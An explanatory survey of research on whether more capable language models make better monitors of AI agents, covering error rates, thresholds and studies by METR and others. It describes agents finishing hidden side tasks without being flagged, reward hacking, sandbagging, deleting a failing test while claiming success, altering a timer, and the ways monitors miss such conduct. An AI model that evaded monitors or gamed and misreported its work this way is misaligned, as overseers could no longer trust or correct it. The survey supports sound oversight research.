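# Why stronger language models are not reliably better monitors of other models

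## What is an AI monitor, and why expect a stronger model to be a better one?

An AI monitor is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that reads another AI model's work and reports whether something is wrong with it. The monitored model is called the agent. It may answer a single question, or it may work alone for hours, writing and running code, browsing the web and calling other software. People cannot read everything agents produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a model did the closer reading in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where the company's models had reached the open internet.

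Models now do much of the work of checking other models, and the strongest one available seems the natural choice for the job. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe assume that a more capable model is a better monitor. There are good arguments for this assumption, but it has exceptions, which matter most where people depend most on the monitor.

### What a monitor reads and what it returns

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test cases for monitors, uses the simplest arrangement. The monitor receives a user's request and either the agent's solution or its trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did. The monitor then judges whether the agent misbehaved. In a second version of the test, a monitor that reports misbehaviour must also quote the evidence.

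Other monitors return a number. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave each agent a main task, such as coaxing a secret out of a small chatbot, and a side task to finish without alerting the monitor, such as installing a software package with a severe security hole. The monitor read the main task, an instruction on what to look for and the transcript of the run. It then returned a probability that the run should be flagged.

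Monitors vary a good deal in how much of the agent's work they see. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares a monitor that reads only the task and the agent's final report with one that also reads the complete log of actions and results. The host computer keeps this log, whereas the agent writes the report itself.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they act. Monitors often read this too, and it usually helps. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. In METR's test, monitors caught GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting in 52% of successful side-task runs when they could not read its reasoning and in 80% when they could. The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's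 reasoning.

But the agent also writes its own reasoning, and that reasoning can mislead. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's incident assessment, relays that a monitor flagged about 1% of a Claude model's actions when it could read reasoning in which the model treated its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring an agent's reasoning but warns that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

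### Monitors, judges and verifiers

Researchers often treat monitors as a kind of judge, which is a model that scores or compares outputs for quality, correctness or safety. A verifier is a judge that checks only whether an output is correct. A monitor looks for something wrong in what the agent did, which may have little to do with whether the final output is good.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that shows how a monitor differs from a judge or a verifier. A coding agent was updating a set of software tests. It could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests. A judge scoring the closing summary for clarity might well give it a high mark. A verifier checking only whether the code compiles would correctly pass it. A monitor has to connect the deletion with the agent's claim that it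 had converted the tests.

The two roles also differ when an agent tries honestly and fails, because a verifier should reject the wrong answer and a monitor should let it pass. *Hacking or Just Failing?* therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. A monitor that just flags bad work would score well on a test where every honest run succeeded, but in practice it would raise false alarms on honest failures.

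### Where developers use them

Monitors operate during training, during evaluations and while agents do real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring both in training and in the company's internal use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of the internal system. The bottom layer consists of probes that read the agent's internal activations. The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond at the end.

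Developers tend to pick strong models for this work. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI built its monitor on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own reasoning models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes using one frontier agent to watch another as typical. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Some safety plans instead choose a weaker monitor, on the grounds that it is less likely to work against its overseers.

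Some monitors review an agent's work after the fact. Others check the agent's actions before they take effect and can block them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes this second use as a core approach to oversight. A false alarm does more harm when the monitor can block actions, because it stops legitimate work.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

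A monitor can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure:

- The **miss rate** is the share of bad cases that the monitor passes as fine. If it passes 20 of 100 bad runs, its miss rate is 20% and it catches 80%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of good cases that the monitor flags as bad. If it flags 50 of 1,000 good runs, its false alarm rate is 5%.

Neither figure means much alone. A monitor that flags everything never misses, and a monitor that flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

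When a monitor returns a score, someone must also choose the threshold at which a run is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. METR set the threshold separately for each pairing of monitor and agent, so that 5% of good runs were flagged. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a bad run that scored 0.03 was not flagged. Fixing the false alarm rate makes the comparison between monitors fair, because a monitor can't do better just by flagging more runs.

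A threshold can be a rule instead of a single number. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model labels individual actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and the system flags a run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. With that rule, the basic version of the system flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs in one dataset and 11.8% of the safe ones.

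Researchers also want a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and they usually use AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three bad runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three good runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a bad run and a good one, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

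A monitor can have a high AUC and still be useless. One that scores 5% of good runs above every bad run, and the other 95% below every bad run, has an AUC of 0.95. Yet at any false alarm rate below 5% it catches no bad runs, because any threshold low enough to flag a bad run also flags that 5% of good runs.

### When misbehaviour is rare

The false alarm rate matters because most agent runs are fine. If 10 out of 10,000 runs are bad, a monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and has a 5% false alarm rate will flag 8 bad runs and about 500 good ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

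The table below varies the example, always for 10,000 runs.

| Bad runs | Share caught | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | about 500 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | about 50 | 13.8% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 24.6% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would greatly reduce the reviewer's workload, while catching every bad run would barely change it. So a stronger model that catches more bad runs but raises just as many false alarms may help the reviewer less than its catch rate suggests.

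The last row is close to one real case. Zhang studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions each. More serious events are much rarer. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which it already knew about. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Filtering in stages reduces the workload, but a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one drops. An earlier Anthropic search, over about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident.

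The miss rate is also hard to know because bad runs are rare and nobody has a full list of them. When UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, it estimated the miss rate from examples people had identified by hand and treated the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound.

### Why capability should help

One reason to expect a stronger model to be a better monitor is that it knows more. One of METR's side tasks was to install and run a program that searches a computer for exploitable weaknesses. After reading a transcript in which the agent downloaded this program, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, put the probability of any unrelated activity at zero. A model that knows what the program does is much more likely to recognize that it is unrelated to the main task.

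Transcripts of agents at work can also be very long, and the suspicious part may take up only a few lines. GPT-4o, a somewhat stronger monitor, read a machine-learning transcript in which the agent stopped halfway through to solve an unrelated combinatorics problem, and it also returned a probability of zero. METR saw more lapses of this kind on longer tasks. A model that can keep track of a long document and the purpose of each step in it should have fewer of them.

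Some tricks can be recognized only by a reader who can work out what the agent was trying to do. In one METR run, the agent's main task was to extract a secret from a small chatbot, and its hidden task was to copy a particular phrase into a file. The agent first tried the phrase on the chatbot as a password guess, then wrote it into the file under the heading of candidate passphrases. This hid the copying well, because an honest agent might also record its failed guesses. A capable enough monitor could treat the choice of such an odd phrase as suspicious. None of METR's monitors gave the run a high score, so this part of the argument is about what more capable monitors could catch.

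More generally, it is easier to check work one could have done oneself. *Hacking or Just Failing?* measures the capability of monitor models by having them attempt the task themselves as agents. A Gemini model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in 2 of 10, and one with 3 billion in none. The more capable monitor was also better at telling cheating from honest failure, and METR likewise found that more capable monitors caught more.

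### What capability does not supply

Some of what a monitor needs has little to do with skill, most clearly the threshold for calling a result suspicious. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to decide which runs were cheating. They agreed on 93.6% of runs overall but only 86.4% on tasks whose data contained no real pattern to learn, mainly because they set different thresholds between noise and a suspicious result. A more capable model will not necessarily set that threshold where its operator would.

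A monitor also has to know the rules the agent must follow. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), an agent works in a team chat with another agent, and the operator forbids a particular action, such as posting a protected value to the channel. The monitor receives the operator's instructions, the task, the name of the forbidden action and the chat history, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Posting a value in a team chat is ordinary behaviour almost everywhere, and is a violation here only because of the operator's rule. A monitor can't learn that rule from general knowledge, because one operator wrote it for one agent.

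A monitor can also be too lenient, noticing suspicious behavior but excusing it, which METR found relatively common. For example, GPT-4o noticed an agent running the program that looks for exploitable weaknesses, but reasoned that this could be part of trying every way to get the secret. Even some of the strongest monitors were too lenient about odd extra steps that METR thought a person would find suspicious. Leniency is a particular worry when the monitor and the agent are the same model or closely related models, as they often are inside AI companies.

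Finally, a monitor is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agent's. If an agent leaves a security hole in its code because it does not recognise the hole, a monitor with the same blind spot will approve the code. Using several monitors helps only if their mistakes also differ from each other's. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad runs and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad runs will get past both, but if they miss the same runs, the second adds nothing. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), which relies on majority votes among model reviewers, cautions that giving models separate roles and separate evidence does not establish that their errors are independent, and that shared misses can push the measured rate of cheating below the true one.

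### The claim under test

The claim is that greater general capability does not guarantee better monitoring. General capability means a model's overall skill, measured by broad benchmarks or by the length of the tasks it can complete. Better monitoring means that, on the same cases, a model has fewer misses at the same false alarm rate, or a higher AUC.

The claim that stronger models are not reliably better monitors means that nobody can tell from a model's general scores how well it will monitor, without testing it on the agents, tasks and kinds of misbehaviour it will actually face. Stronger models could still be better monitors on average, even by a wide margin. One solid case in which the weaker of two models monitors better is enough to show that greater capability doesn't guarantee better monitoring, though in small experiments an apparent reversal may be chance. A developer choosing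 a monitor needs to know how often such reversals happen, how large they are and whether anything predicts them.

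## Do more capable models catch more misbehaviour?

In most studies that compare monitors, the more capable ones catch more misbehaviour, but the gain varies widely. Some of that variation reflects how readily a model flags behaviour as suspicious rather than how skilled it is.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

In January 2026 Yang and colleagues released AutoMonitor-Bench, which tests 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. The samples come in 1,505 pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same request, one that misbehaves and one that does not, so a monitor can't do well just by learning which requests are risky. There are three kinds of misbehaviour:

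- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 samples) include harmful answers to questions, and insecure code for a task that also has a secure solution.
- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 samples) covers wrong answers that the agent gave because something in the request pointed to them, such as a user's remark that the answer is surely D. The researchers kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint.
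- **Specification gaming** (876 samples) covers agents that exploit a gap in how someone will check their work. One request asks for a memo with three academic references and mentions that the checker does not verify them. The misbehaving agent invents the references. Two reviewers had to agree on each label.

Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest miss rates, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest. Capability explains these extremes more easily than the rankings between them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the eighth-lowest miss rate, while the much larger and newer GPT-oss-120b had the fourth-highest.

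The false alarm rates help explain this puzzle. Llama 3.1 8B raised the most false alarms and GPT-oss-120b the fewest. Across all 22 models, the correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was -0.54, so models that missed less tended to flag more good responses. This relationship is moderate, and differences in false alarm rates account for about 29% of the variation in miss rates. Some models did worse than others on both measures, and a few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, kept both kinds of error fairly low.

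### How a threshold can pass for skill

Suppose a monitor gives every run a suspicion score, and the scores of good and bad runs form two bell curves of the same width, with the peak for bad runs two standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates good runs from bad ones perfectly.

With the threshold halfway between the peaks, the monitor misses 16% of bad runs and flags 16% of good ones. If the operator raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 5% of good runs, it misses 36% of bad ones. The monitor's ability to tell good runs from bad has not changed, and its AUC is 0.92 in both cases.

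A better monitor can rank below a worse one on a leaderboard sorted by miss rate, because miss rate also depends on where the threshold is set. A second monitor whose curves are 2.5 standard deviations apart would have an AUC of 0.96. With its threshold set to flag 2% of good runs, it would miss 33% of bad runs, about twice as many as the first monitor did with its threshold halfway between its curves.

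A model that answers only yes or no, as in AutoMonitor-Bench, still has a threshold of this kind, but the operator can't see it or set it directly. This makes it hard to tell from the leaderboard whether larger models are better monitors. The table below compares larger and smaller models from the same series by their rank among the 22 models (1 is best).

| Larger and smaller model | Place by miss rate | Place by false alarm rate |
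|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano | 1 and 14 | 19 and 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 2 and 9 | 17 and 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | 3 and 8 | 21 and 22 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-0.6B | 12 and 22 | 10 and 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 1.5B | 20 and 18 | 12 and 16 |

The larger model missed less misbehaviour in four of the five pairs. Only the larger Llama model also raised fewer false alarms than its smaller counterpart, and it still ranked near the bottom on false alarms. In every other pair, the model that missed less raised more false alarms. The same trade-off can appear between versions of a model. GLM-4.7 missed more than GLM-4.6 but raised far fewer false alarms, so the update looks worse on miss rate alone.

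Changing the prompt also moves the threshold. The next table shows how four monitors' results changed when they had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. The last column gives the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that would produce each pair of error rates. This distance is a rough guide, because it pools all three kinds of misbehaviour and assumes the curves are equally wide.

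| Monitor | Prompt | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | verdict only | 15% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | with evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | verdict only | 17% | 41% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | with evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | verdict only | 36% | 32% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | with evidence | 25% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict only | 30% | 39% | 0.8 |
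| Qwen3-14B | with evidence | 20% | 36% | 1.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many cases when it had to quote evidence, but it was no better at telling good responses from bad. The same was true of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Thresholds don't explain every difference in the table, since Gemini 2.5 Flash separated good responses from bad clearly better than GPT-4o-mini did with either prompt.

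The benchmark provides less evidence about the strongest models. Monitoring at scale is expensive, so Yang and colleagues mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They included GPT-5-Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not GPT-5 or the larger Claude models. They also did not compare error rates with any measure of general capability. The 22 models differ in ways other than general capability, including whether they reason before answering. The thinking version of one small Qwen model missed fewer cases than the non-thinking version.

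### Evidence that capability helps

METR's test of monitors, published in January 2026, avoids the threshold problem because it held the false alarm rate at 5%. METR gauged capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Among monitors ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, those with longer time horizons caught more misbehaviour.

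More capable agents were also harder to catch. When monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the monitor's and the agent's time horizons helped predict how often the agent finished its side task without being flagged. If that pattern holds more widely, a monitor's capability matters mainly in relation to the agent's, and a developer who upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor should expect it to miss more misbehaviour.

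METR calls this work early-stage, and it used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, most of them short. The thresholds are noisy, because even with 120 good runs, only about six determine where a 5% threshold falls. In the worst cases, the uncertainty in the results spans about 50 percentage points. Some older models could not fit the longest transcripts into their input, and METR gave each of these failures a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs but fewer than 4% for most other monitors, which makes the weakest monitor look worse than it is at judging transcripts it can read. These failures probably do not explain the whole trend, because most involved transcripts that included the agent's reasoning, and METR drew its main trend from transcripts without that reasoning.

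In October 2025, METR measured how good the best monitors are in absolute terms, using MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. It tested monitors on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed by hand. The monitors had to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by breaking or ignoring the rules of the task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could.

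With a simple prompt, the best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall. Anthropic's Claude models did rather poorly. METR suspects this is because it gave every model the same prompt and spent little effort tuning it. A ranking made this way partly reflects how well the prompt suits each model.

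MALT also found that most monitors gave scores at or near 0 or 10, which leaves an operator few thresholds to choose from. GPT-5 did better than the others in this respect. Monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR expects more capable monitors and better prompts to reduce such mistakes.

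The catch rates in MALT are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. The dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and its clearest examples of sandbagging come from an agent that METR had instructed to sandbag. Agents given such instructions often made little effort to hide what they were doing.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* is much smaller, but it compares two monitors on identical inputs. The study's agent checks delivery records for a list of orders, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. An honest agent that gets some quantities wrong can get the same inflated score.

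The weaker monitor, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, either missed most of the cheating or flagged most of the honest failures, depending on its prompt. With one prompt it caught 4 of 14 cheating runs and flagged none of 35 honest failures. With another it caught 13 of the 14 but also flagged 20 of the 35. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the same inputs as the Llama model under the first prompt, caught 9 of the 14 and flagged one honest failure. Its AUC was 0.80, against 0.64 for the Llama model. Gemini's AUC is uncertain because there were only 14 cheating runs, and its 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The two models also differ in training data and design, so capability may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, in this case replacing the monitor made it possible to catch most of the cheating with only one false alarm, which rewriting the Llama model's prompt did not.

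### Where the gain is small or absent

A much stronger model may add little on easy material. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that designs teams of AI agents and uses a monitor to read each team's log and report what went wrong. The monitor looks for nine types of failure, such as repeating a step needlessly, forgetting earlier information, or reasoning towards one answer and then giving another. The researchers labelled 100 logs by hand for all nine types, giving 900 yes-or-no judgements, and compared four models' judgements with these labels.

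| Monitor | Accuracy | Wrong judgements out of 900 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | 46 | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 34 | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 32 | $4.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 96.6% | 31 | $3.62 |

GPT-5.4 is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and cost about 16 times as much to run, but its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher, so Yue and colleagues kept the cheaper model. GPT-5.4 made 30% fewer errors, but this is a difference of only 14 judgements and could be due to chance.

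High accuracy can also hide missed failures when failures are uncommon. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the monitor with a random one that reported each type of failure 11% of the time. If real failures are about that common, a monitor that never reported anything would score about 89%. All four models would then score between 89% and 100%, so a sizeable difference in miss rates could produce only a small difference in accuracy. The study does not give miss rates and false alarm rates separately. The failures were also ordinary mistakes that no agent was trying to hide.

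*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) challenges the trend more strongly. Xu tested nine monitors, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each monitor read short exchanges in which a user asks for some of their own data and an assistant states a value. In the bad cases, the value belongs to a different customer. Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed. Guessing gives 50%.

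The design includes a mathematical limit on what any monitor could achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the good and bad exchanges look. It is 0 when they look identical and 1 when they never look alike. If a leaked birth date looks just like one the user might have, TV is 0, and no monitor can beat guessing, however capable it is. As expected, all nine monitors scored about 50% on such cases.

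At the other end of the scale, with TV at 1, every leaked value was of the wrong type, as when the assistant gives the user's delivery address as "O+", a blood group. A 20-line program that checks whether a value is possible for its field scored 100%, while the nine monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. The monitors' scores were almost unrelated to their capability, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

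Xu argues that the monitors lacked a procedure rather than ability. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised the average of seven of the monitors from 58.9% to 83.8%. This is strong evidence that the models could recognize the error once they knew to look for it, though capability could still partly explain the remaining gap of about 16 points.

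Thresholds may have hidden a trend here as well. Several of the frontier models gave the same verdict on almost everything they read. In cases that no monitor could have decided, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean exchanges. A capable monitor with a bad threshold can score badly on a measure like this one. In the earlier example, with bell curves two standard deviations apart, the halfway threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 84%, but a threshold low enough to flag 84% of good runs gives 58%.

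In one case, the weaker monitor beat the stronger one. *Hacking or Just Failing?* includes a form of cheating that none of the prompts mention, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them to raise the completed share. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of the 25 runs with this cheating. Its responses usually described the extra work correctly, but did not link it to the higher score, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The weaker Llama model, given the full log, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest failures.

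The verdicts alone show a clear reversal. But all 25 of the Llama model's explanations wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list. The model seems to have reacted to any change in the list and mistaken an addition for a removal. When it received extra details about each change, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures. A developer could use such a monitor to detect this one trick, but would have little reason to expect it to catch the next one. All the cheating runs also followed a single script.

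### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different ranges of models. METR compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5, and the two monitors in *Hacking or Just Failing?* differed enormously in how often they could do the task themselves. With gaps that large, an effect of capability is easy to detect. AutoMonitor-Bench left out most of the expensive models, and the four in *AutoRAS* were all good enough to do the job well. Range can't be the whole explanation, because Xu's monitors also differed widely. But Xu tested only nine models, and with that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Xu's result therefore rules out a very strong trend but not a moderate one.

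None of these comparisons includes the newest flagship models. METR's trend stops at GPT-5, and extending it to later models means assuming it continues unchanged.

Difficulty matters because a more capable model can do better only where there is room for improvement. In *AutoRAS*, GPT-4o-mini already got about 95% of the judgements right. A better model also can't help when the transcript doesn't contain the evidence, such as when a leaked value looks ordinary. Strong monitors caught some of METR's side tasks nearly every time, while weak ones often missed them, and a trend shows up best on tasks like these.

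The choice of measure may matter most. In the two studies with the clearest gains from capability, monitors returned a score, and the researchers reported either the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate or the AUC. In the three studies where the trend is weak, unclear or missing, monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts, which depend on both a model's skill and how readily it raises the alarm. Five studies are too few to prove that the measure explains the difference, since they also vary in tasks and models. But a developer who switches to a stronger model and still asks for yes-or-no verdicts takes on that model's threshold for raising the alarm, and could miss more misbehaviour than before.

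## Why does a good judge on one task fail on another?

The safety judge that does best on one set of cases is often not the best on others. So a developer who can't choose a monitor by its general scores also can't rely on testing several models on one set of cases and keeping the best.

### Rankings change with the dataset and the language

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested how well 13 judges apply a safety policy. Ten were general-purpose models, from the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, had extra training as safety judges.

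The judges were tested on three human-labeled datasets, which together cover five languages. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and about half of them depend on local knowledge such as slang. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests that refer to words or events from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The third dataset is a sample of 1,000 cases from Sorry-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests with models' replies. For each case, the judge had to decide whether the reply complied with the request.

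Judges' scores on one dataset correlated only weakly with their scores on another, and the correlations were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges on MultilingualPrompts and the best on NovelPrompts. The ranking of judges could also change with the language. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

Some of this reordering may be chance, because each language has only about 195 requests. With that many requests, a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so closely matched judges could easily swap ranks. But a developer who uses a test of that size to pick a judge faces the same uncertainty.

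Gaps in knowledge explain part of the variation. When the researchers added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term to each NovelPrompts request, the judges' average F1 score rose by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. With the explanations, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explanations made no consistent difference on MultilingualPrompts, probably because most judges already knew the local terms.

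A judge can also fail because safety filters stop it from answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable answer on more than 10% of the Sorry-Bench cases for this reason, so the researchers left it out of that test. A monitor that has to read harmful text could fail in the same way, however good its judgement.

More capable models tended to be better judges. Among the ten general-purpose judges, scores on tests of general and multilingual knowledge correlated with judging skill at 0.62 on average for MultilingualPrompts and 0.68 for NovelPrompts. These correlations account for 38% and 46% of the variation in judging skill, so more than half is unexplained, and there can be many exceptions. Tiny Aya, for example, came first on the Korean knowledge test and last at judging Korean requests.

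Models' skill at following instructions did not correlate significantly with their skill at judging on any dataset. This is surprising, since a judge's task is to apply written instructions. But with only ten models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation.

### Which policy a judge applies

A judge may have the knowledge a task requires and still apply the wrong policy. Developers train models to treat some content as unsafe, and a judge may follow that training instead of the policy in its prompt. Alloula and colleagues define steerability as the degree to which a judge follows a changed policy. They measure the share of verdicts that change when the policy changes but the request stays the same, and compare it with the share that should change.

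An ordinary accuracy test does not measure steerability. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.02. The policy was close to the one the models had already learned, so they could score about as well without it.

The original policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allows neutral information about all of these except child sexual abuse. The researchers wrote two variants. Under Policy A, any mention of self-harm is safe and any mention of sexual content is unsafe. Under Policy B, any mention of the five subjects is unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

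To check whether the judges failed because they could not follow an unfamiliar policy, the researchers wrote an absurd one under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics. The judges then applied the same policy to MultilingualPrompts, where every request was now safe because none mentioned sports. Most still got these right, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models got between 15% and 45% wrong, even though they could follow the policy when it didn't require them to call harmful content safe.

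In another test, the researchers asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2, using the same five subjects but never mentioning safety. Under the changed policies, steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required. This suggests that the judges had understood the requests and the rules, but that the labels "safe" and "unsafe" had led them to judge more as they had been trained to.

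The table shows the judges' average balanced accuracy under each changed policy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Material judged | Policy A, safety labels | Policy A, neutral labels | Policy B, safety labels | Policy B, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts, requests | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| MultilingualPrompts, with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| NovelPrompts, requests | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
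| NovelPrompts, with replies | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Sorry-Bench, with replies | 80.2% | 82.7% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one they lowered it by 19 points, to about the level of guessing. Steerability counts every changed verdict, including changes from right to wrong, so a more steerable judge is not always more accurate.

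The neutral prompt also laid out the rules differently, stating the correct category for each kind of content. Clearer instructions may account for some of the improvement. Accuracy under the original policy was similar with both kinds of label, but the judges did equally well there with no policy at all, so this result does not show whether clearer instructions helped.

Capability does not explain which judges were steerable. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, although both are strong models. Steerability was not consistently related to accuracy either, so a developer has to test for steerability separately.

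The results suggest that a monitor can most easily enforce an operator's rule when the rule is unrelated to what the monitor learned about safety. A ban on posting a certain value in a team chat is this kind of rule, like the ball-sports rule. Errors are more likely when the rule contradicts the monitor's training, for example if a security company allows its agents to run attacks that the monitor has learned to treat as harmful.

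Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive. They gave four small, inexpensive models records of agents at work and switched from a strict safety policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. Under a lenient policy, a judge has to excuse borderline conduct, which probably conflicts less with its training than reversing the rule on a whole subject. The sample also had a high share of ambiguous cases, half compared with about a tenth in the source dataset, so a small shift could change more verdicts.

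Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of the same judges' verdicts, on top of those that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. Greater capability may therefore make a judge less sensitive to wording, even if it does not make the judge follow a policy that contradicts its training.

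### Does skill at answering predict skill at judging?

One argument for strong monitors is that models can more easily check work they could have done themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei et al., 2025) tested this with 11 models and 21 tasks. Each model answered questions and then judged whether other models' answers to the same questions were correct.

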